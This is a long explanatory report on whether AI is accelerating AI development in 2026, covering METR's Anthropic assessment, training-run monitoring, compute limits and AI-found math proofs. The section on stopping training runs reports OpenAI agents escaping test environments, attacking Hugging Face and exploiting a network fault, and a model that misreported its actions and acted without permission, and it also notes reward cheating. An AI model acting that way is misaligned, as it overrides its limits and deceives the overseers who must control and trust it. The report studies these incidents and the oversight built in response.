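Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up again after October 2025, when AI was doing much more of the company's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and data on training methods, computing power, headcount and the use of agents. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

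METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of those who worked on the project held this view, though there was some disagreement within the team.

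The main public evidence of faster progress is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes the assessment as saying that the past year's gain on benchmarks matched that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

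METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and guesses the share at about 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share seems to have grown since then.

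AI sped up the work mainly as an assistant. Staff told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but they saw "signs of life" that it might soon. The acceleration is therefore evidence that AI helps improve AI, but not that it does so autonomously.

METR had not expected this result. Because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, it had thought that a marked acceleration would require remarkable growth in some other input. Outside forecasters had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR changed its mind after seeing the data, so its assessment is less likely to have merely confirmed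 what its staff already believed.

Employees reported much larger gains in informal Slack polls. On average, those who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

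By Redwood Research's formula, if staff worked 12 times as fast with the same chips, overall progress would be about three times as fast. The 80% guess implies that AI has raised the pace of progress from 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times, a factor of about 1.7. By the same formula, staff would need to work about 3.5 times as fast to produce that increase, so METR's estimate could hold even if employees were exaggerating their speed-up more than threefold.

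METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of chips or data, or algorithms that had become too hard to improve. It found no evidence of a significant one, but it has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's full assessment of about 100 pages. The redactions include important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

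Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

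Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one sceptic of an intelligence explosion objected that the assessment "is missing too much". Critics also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

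These are good reasons to want a second assessment, though they do not suggest any particular error, and it is to METR's credit that it disclosed them. The public evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster is much stronger than the public evidence for the 80% figure, which depends on material that outsiders cannot see.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety thresholds. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) linked to a TechCrunch article with a headline reporting Anthropic's warning that it was "very close" to AI that builds itself. This is considerably stronger than McCandlish's statement, but the headline doesn't include a measure of how close.

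### The August risk report

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report published on 14 August, which covered the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains.

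The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR said that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

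The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it affects how Anthropic judges its own risk. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, based on the assessment and the policy, that Anthropic has already crossed it.

This was also a different kind of risk from the one Anthropic had mainly considered in February, when its argument focused on whether a model could automate research. METR (2026) objected that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. By October, METR had concluded that this was probably happening.

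### Other explanations for Anthropic's faster progress

Reasoning training could explain some of the rise. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, about 11 months into METR's 19-month comparison period. If scores rose by 10 points a year before then and by 20 points a year afterward, the average for the period would be about 14 points a year. Steady progress of 20 points a year after October 2025 would then look like a 1.4-fold acceleration, although the pace had not changed since February. METR lists an unusually slow start as one reason its estimate might be too high. Reasoning training alone would explain the whole 1.9-fold acceleration only if it had raised the pace much more than in this example.

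In spring 2026, larger models were a strong candidate explanation for the apparent speedup in AI progress. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend, but it was only one model, and possibly an unusually large one. If its size caused the jump, later models should have gone back to improving at the old rate. Mowshowitz concedes that one could still argue this had happened, based on public models alone.

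The unreleased models make that argument much weaker. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Progress therefore stayed fast after Mythos. METR found that total training compute had not begun to grow faster, which also counts against size as the main cause.

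The choice of benchmarks is a more serious concern. Anthropic's index measures tasks with checkable answers, and models are now close to the maximum score on a growing number of its tests. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that earlier Claude models may have scored below their actual ability, which would exaggerate Anthropic's later gains. Alternatively, it suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's own scores could be the better guide to progress.

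Curves that combine several companies can also mislead, because they can get steeper when a fast-growing company's share of the total rises, even if no company speeds up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. METR's main figure avoids this problem by comparing Anthropic only with itself.

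### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind reported no comparable acceleration. In October 2026, it said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

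At Google, the share of new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Claude writes only a slightly larger share of Anthropic's code, yet only Anthropic's models seem to be improving faster than before. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor guide to how fast a laboratory's models improve.

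AI could have contributed a lot even though the index rose steadily. In the growth model, progress slows unless research effort grows, and AI could have supplied the extra effort needed to keep progress steady. But Google DeepMind's data are evidence against a self-improvement loop that was already strong enough to accelerate progress there.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors, so his remark does not contradict the finding that people still steer the work. It may also reflect newer models than the October data. But he offered no measurement, and faster releases don't necessarily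 mean larger improvements.

The two companies' results may differ because each used its own index, and because Anthropic let outsiders examine its data while Google DeepMind assessed itself. Anthropic may also benefit more from its agents. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers would be consistent with some companies having sped up considerably and others hardly at all.

### Benchmarks and real work

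Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. He compares them with OpenAI's and Google's records of how well agents do on real work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or well-known forecasts would predict.

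He is clearly right about the level. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had reached a 12-hour horizon on METR's test eight months earlier. The tasks may explain part of the gap, since a real laboratory's code is larger and messier than a benchmark's, and the goals are less clear.

Whether progress on real work is also slower depends on the success rate chosen. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's figures for March and October gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. That is a doubling roughly every five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough, because it uses only two ranges of task length for each month and researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. But it supports Naam's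 point about reliability, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, setting a record for the 50% horizon but not for the 80% horizon.

Reliability matters especially for self-improvement. If an agent gets half its tasks right, a person has to check all of them, which limits how much faster research can go. A doubling of benchmark progress could therefore overstate how much AI's usefulness to researchers has grown. METR acknowledges this but also notes that growth in its main measure has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

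### What compounding would look like

A doubled pace could come from a one-off speed-up or from a feedback loop that is still getting stronger. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and has just started rising by 20. The table shows how far it would rise from then on if the new pace faded, held steady or kept increasing.

| Time since the pace doubled | Pace falls by a third each year | Pace stays the same | Pace rises by half each year |
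|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.1 points | 10 points | 11.1 points |
| 1 year | 16.4 points | 20 points | 24.7 points |
| 2 years | 27.4 points | 40 points | 61.7 points |

The steady and compounding cases differ by about one point after six months, the same as the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and by more than 20 points after two years. Anthropic had been progressing at its faster pace for about a year when METR finished its work, and the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to determine whether the pace changed within that year. METR did see evidence that some growth rates had recently increased further. If several more models continued that pattern, it would become hard to argue that the pace had doubled once and then held steady.

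Even a curve that keeps getting steeper would not be enough to show that AI is the cause. If Anthropic bought chips faster than before, its scores would rise faster without any stronger feedback from AI research. A better measure is the growth rate of software efficiency, which is how fast the computation needed for a given score falls. For self-improvement to be compounding, that rate would have to keep rising after adjusting for extra staff and chips, and AI's contribution to research would have to rise with it.

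*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI has to supply more research labour, more labour has to increase total research effort, and more effort has to produce more capable AI. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first step, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour, but only slightly more confident in the second. A doubled pace of progress rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain from extra labour, but a shortage could still limit gains later. Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs.

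How the acceleration bears on the third step depends on what caused it. If AI supplied most of the extra research effort, as METR thinks, the acceleration is mainly evidence about the first step. If a new method such as training by reward made progress easier, the acceleration is evidence that research effort now achieves more, though perhaps only until the method's easy gains run out.

Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate its own research sooner than he had thought, but he has raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

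## What AI development still needs from people and the physical world

METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's work mainly as an assistant, so people must still supply something that AI does not. In October 2026, the research organisation RAND published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues. They found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

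The finding covers only what companies have made public, so a laboratory could have a more autonomous system than any RAND knew about. Sarma and colleagues add that neither the laboratories nor the leading hardware vendors report systematically on how much research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas generated by AI. In February 2026, Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the automation of AI research would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors".

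Other evidence makes this unlikely at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR reached its conclusion about Anthropic after seeing the company's private data, and OpenAI has said that people still set its priorities. The UK government's AI Security Institute described the industry in similar terms in its *Technical primer* of 30 November, though it added that in some projects AI also proposes and tests its own ideas. There is far less evidence about companies such as xAI, whose chief executive has made some of the strongest claims.

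### Aims, data and experiments

Work on a new model starts with choosing what to try. As of August 2026, OpenAI's agents were still doing little high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Cheaper labour from AI has not made the choice easier. At Anthropic, people working with Claude now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so somebody has to turn most of them down.

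AI and people both prepare training data. In guidelines published on 29 September, OpenAI recommended having agents clean the data, alongside manual review and quality checks, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. One danger is that a model gets rewarded for cheating when it finds a loophole in a practice problem.

AI can also write training data, which matters because models are growing faster than the supply of new human text. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own raw output stop improving or get worse. A possible remedy is to use extra computing power to find better answers and train the next model on those. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman skill at chess and Go in a similar way. The rules of those games determine who has won, but in most other subjects people still have to supply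 a way to tell which answers are better.

Agents can run experiments largely unaided, but in the shadow evaluations they struggled to decide which hypothesis deserved a week of computing, as R&D World put it. A digital researcher that thought faster would still have to wait for each experiment to finish. OpenAI expects that computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

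### How automation created a review bottleneck

When people wrote all the code, they wrote it slowly enough for their colleagues to keep up with reviewing it. Anthropic now reports that human review has become a bottleneck, which could happen even if its reviewers work as fast as before.

Suppose a team writes 100 changes a day and can review 120. If agents raise the number written to 300, the team can still review only 120, so its output of reviewed changes rises by 20% while the backlog grows by 180 a day. In Burtsev's criticality model, this bottleneck lowers closure, the fraction of a gain that survives to help build the next model.

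The team can hire reviewers, slow its agents down or let AI do some of the reviewing. If an AI reviewer cleared two thirds of the 300 daily changes, people would have only 100 left to read and all 300 could go through, but people would never see the other 200. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers took over much of the work.

People review code for tampering as well as ordinary bugs. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence future AI systems. An AI reviewer could help catch this, unless the attacker had compromised the reviewer too.

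Shared infrastructure is also under strain. According to Anthropic, developers made about a billion commits on GitHub in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week. Anthropic expects organisations may get better at finding and fixing such bottlenecks, in which case review would slow progress only temporarily.

### Who can stop a training run

AI does most of the monitoring during a training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the run. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity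 it monitors.

The investigators rely partly on the reasoning a model writes as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that, according to other research, this reasoning does not always accurately describe the model's goals. People decide whether to stop, but they depend on AI for the information that prompts the decision.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced its first long pause in training. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

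The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be training offline exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert.

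OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. When it resumed on 1 October, it replaced agents' live internet access with an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company has also built a control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

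The pauses are strong evidence that people at OpenAI could still stop AI development in the autumn of 2026, and were willing to do so even at considerable cost. They are weaker evidence that AI needs people to improve, because AI could in principle do all the work of building its successor while people kept the power to halt it.

The power to stop a system also doesn't help if nobody knows that something is wrong. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Staff would have had plenty of time to intervene.

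### Judging and releasing a model

After a model is trained, people still decide whether it can be used and released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. A group of company leaders may review decisions about whether a model advances, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the same group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations.

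AI does much of the testing that informs such decisions. For example, OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from its training environments. The models found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Staff can use these results to fix the environments, but they also have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

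OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a score cannot easily replace this judgement. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report its actions accurately, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

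The model had also improved at persisting with difficult tasks, so an automatic loop that rewarded persistence might have kept it as the best version so far. People at OpenAI rejected it because they cared more about honesty and the model staying within its permissions. AI could apply those standards too, once someone had specified them and decided how much persistence to give up for them.

However, shelving a release does not necessarily interrupt self-improvement. A company can still use an unreleased model in its own research, and OpenAI had another Astra model ready for the public by November.

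### Chips, power and money

AI helps to design chips and to run data centres more efficiently, but outside companies have to manufacture the chips, build the data centres and generate the electricity. Anthropic's filings for its share sale show how much it depends on them. By November 2026, the company had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

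Much of this computing power goes into making better models. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that at least $5.9 billion of that paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers took $2.4 billion. Anthropic said its customers had consistently wanted more computing power than it had, so research and sales compete for the same chips.

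More money cannot quickly fix a chip shortage. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. When demand exceeded its plans in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, which got it more of the existing chips. A new chip plant takes several years to build and equip, so chips for delivery in 2027 have to come from plants that are already running or well under construction.

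Anthropic has reserved $125 billion to $150 billion worth of computing capacity that it expects to become available between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Its prospectus warns that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay power connections, and that chips and data centre equipment could run short. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June the US energy regulator ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. If an AI designed a better model overnight and that model needed more chips, it would still have to wait for the chips, data centre equipment and power connections.

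Lenders and investors also have to agree to fund AI development. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that deliveries should begin in 2027 and that Broadcom will cover part of the loss if Anthropic cannot pay. Good AI can attract such funding by earning revenue, but lenders and investors can change their minds.

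Estimates by Genewein and colleagues give a rough idea of how much progress depends on these outside inputs. They put the yearly growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, at

1.5 (more computing per dollar) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11

That is about 3.5 doublings a year, of which 0.6 come from better hardware, 1.3 from higher spending and 1.6 from better algorithms. More than half of the growth comes from hardware and spending. If spending stopped rising, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year instead of threefold to keep the same pace. That is about 2.9 doublings a year, 1.8 times the old rate. AI might achieve that speed-up, which is almost as large as the doubling METR found at Anthropic, but it would only keep overall progress at its old pace.

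### Does dependence on people disqualify the claim?

CSET observed that the same use of AI in research looks to some people like the start of Good's feedback loop and to others like something much more mundane, tools in a process that people run. They disagree partly about what counts as self-improvement. The AI Security Institute uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation that needs no human intervention. By December 2025, the term already had looser uses. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) reserved it for a system that designs successively better versions of itself, changing its weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. They called this vision "currently theoretical" and classed much of what the media and industry said about self-improvement separately, as metaphor and rhetoric.

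Older definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in what outside input they allow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Nick Bostrom's 2014 account, in which an early AI designs an improved version of itself, so what matters is who does the designing. In 2013, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which included investment in more computing power and faster computers, so buying chips can be part of the process he described.

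Needing chips and electricity is a poor reason to deny that AI improves itself, because human intelligence depends on outside support too. Genewein and colleagues argue that people became more capable largely through shared knowledge, tools and the division of labour. They point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. A shortage of electricity could slow or end AI's self-improvement, just as a famine could have ended Einstein's research.

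The comparison fails for goals and evaluation, because the farmers who fed Einstein did not choose his problems or check his equations, while people at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose AI's problems and check its work. Their decisions determine which changes are kept in the next model. The table sorts the inputs by whether autonomous recursive self-improvement would require AI to supply them.

| Input | Main supplier in late 2026 | Must AI supply it for self-improvement to be autonomous? |
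|---|---|---|
| Aims and priorities | People | Yes |
| Code and running experiments | AI, with human direction and review | Yes |
| Judging which results to build on | People, with help from AI | Yes |
| Permission to continue or release | People | No, if people only hold a veto |
| Chips, power and money | Outside industry and investors | No |

Self-improvement can compound without being autonomous, as long as the human work on each new model keeps shrinking or speeding up. Suppose each model requires 20 days of human decisions that nobody can delegate or make in advance. A laboratory that builds models one after another can then produce at most 18 a year, however fast AI does the rest. If the next model instead requires 10 days and the one after that 5, the limit keeps rising, and people may never hold the process to a fixed pace.

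In 2026, human involvement in AI development decreased in some ways and increased in others. Anthropic's staff corrected Claude less often and gave it longer tasks. OpenAI added safety reviews and paused twice, for about 25 days in total, and it acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the possible limits on AI progress, but they think competition between companies and countries could override it.

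People also disagree about how much the remaining human work matters. Anthropic notes that big ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Weston and Foerster put more weight on the big ideas. They think AI still needs breakthroughs that nobody has found, and point out that researchers reached each past breakthrough only after many smaller results and dead ends. Both could be right, in which case AI would speed up the work between breakthroughs, but people would still have to find the next one. Anthropic accepts that if good research judgement cannot come from more data and computing power, progress might stall until someone has a new idea.

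### The case for improving together

In a paper written at Meta, Weston and Foerster say they think that trying to remove people from AI research is a mistake. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI to do research with people. People and AI would work together to choose problems, create benchmarks, design and run experiments, and analyse what went wrong. People would gain knowledge and skills, and the AI would become a better research partner. Weston and Foerster want developers to improve AI's ability to collaborate by measuring it and training for it, as they did for coding.

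They expect this to be faster than autonomous self-improvement because people and AI are currently good at different things. They also expect it to be safer, because people could correct the direction of the research at every step instead of discovering at the end that the AI had pursued the wrong goal.

The paper is a position paper with no experiments. Anthropic's later test of weak models supervising strong ones gives the proposal some support, because agents did better when people assigned their research directions, though worse when people prescribed each step. The guidance that helped was limited and came at the start, so people played a much smaller role than in the partnership Weston and Foerster propose.

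Weston and Foerster's argument about speed may also stop holding. They expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and once people become the slowest part of the process, a laboratory that keeps them closely involved will fall behind one that does not. The argument about safety would remain, but a company acting on it would then have to accept slower progress than its competitors. They expect even successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so they are proposing a safer route to self-improvement more than a permanent alternative.

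Relying on people would make AI development safer only if those people still understood the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no clear reason and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

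## Signs outside the laboratories in mathematics, the economy and expert opinion

If the singularity had begun, people outside the AI companies should be able to see signs of it. Those who say it has begun often point to mathematics, where AI settled several famous problems in 2026. Economic statistics and researchers' forecasts are less dramatic, but they are better evidence on the wider changes that Vinge and Kurzweil had in mind.

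### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős rescaled the grid so that many diagonal pairs were one unit apart, which gave about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

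On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. To build these arrangements, it used number systems from algebraic number theory, a subject with no obvious connection to distances between points.

The model was built for general reasoning, and OpenAI tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. One employee ran the model and two others checked the proof, according to computer scientist Bill Gasarch's post *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Nine outside mathematicians then wrote a simpler version of the proof. One of them, Will Sawin, worked out that δ can be 0.014.

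Gasarch reports that Gary Marcus considers the proof AI-assisted, whereas the nine mathematicians describe it as AI-generated. Gasarch agrees with the mathematicians but thinks the distinction may be a matter of degree. Some of his readers suspected that OpenAI had adjusted its system until it succeeded. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that in November a study in PNAS found that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, could reproduce the result by itself in eight attempts. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on special tuning.

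Gasarch notes that the ideas in the proof already existed, but the right combination was hard to find, and most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. In May, he thought such successes might be rare, but the next one came two months later.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial functions, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function never flattens space, so nearby inputs give different outputs. The conjecture was that distant inputs would then give different outputs too, making the whole function reversible.

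This function of three numbers is a counterexample:

F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand in a few minutes, but finding the function was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. For the determinant to be constant, 1,299 coefficients have to cancel, but a general polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

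Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 20 July after working with Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof-checking program the same day. Their paper, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, records that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the counterexample.

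Tao then worked through a geometric explanation of why it works. When a cubic polynomial is the product of three different linear factors, it can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. The function amounts to multiplying those two factors together, so three inputs can give the same output. The conjecture is still open for functions of two numbers.

### VP ≠ VNP

In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that some formulas that are easy to write down are impossible to calculate efficiently. His main example was the permanent of a table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. For a table with 13 rows and columns, each quantity has more than six billion terms when written out in full. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids calculating every term, but Valiant thought the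 permanent had none.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that he was right. No method that uses only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written programs verified Anthropic's version. The result does not settle the better-known question of whether P equals NP.

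People did less here than with the unit distance conjecture. Valiant had posed the problem, but programs did the checking, and according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician had yet checked its proof. OpenAI had already released 372 results at once on 6 October. The next day, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on one of the problems, found OpenAI's paper on it impossible to read without help from AI.

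### Does faster matrix multiplication speed up AI?

One result from November concerns multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which takes up most of the computing time in neural networks. The school method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.807. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this cuts the count from 1,073,741,824 to 282,475,249, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. By 2024, mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.371, and many thought it could approach 2.

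In October, an OpenAI model proved that methods exist with exponents as close to 9/4, or 2.25, as anyone likes. On 24 November, OpenAI published the model's argument that no method can have a lower exponent. Any method needs at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted, according to iXBT. The proof works by contradiction. A faster method would make it possible to check lists for repeated entries with less calculation than mathematicians know to be necessary. The Lean version of the proof covers only methods that never divide. Mathematicians still need to check the paper's wider claim, which allows division.

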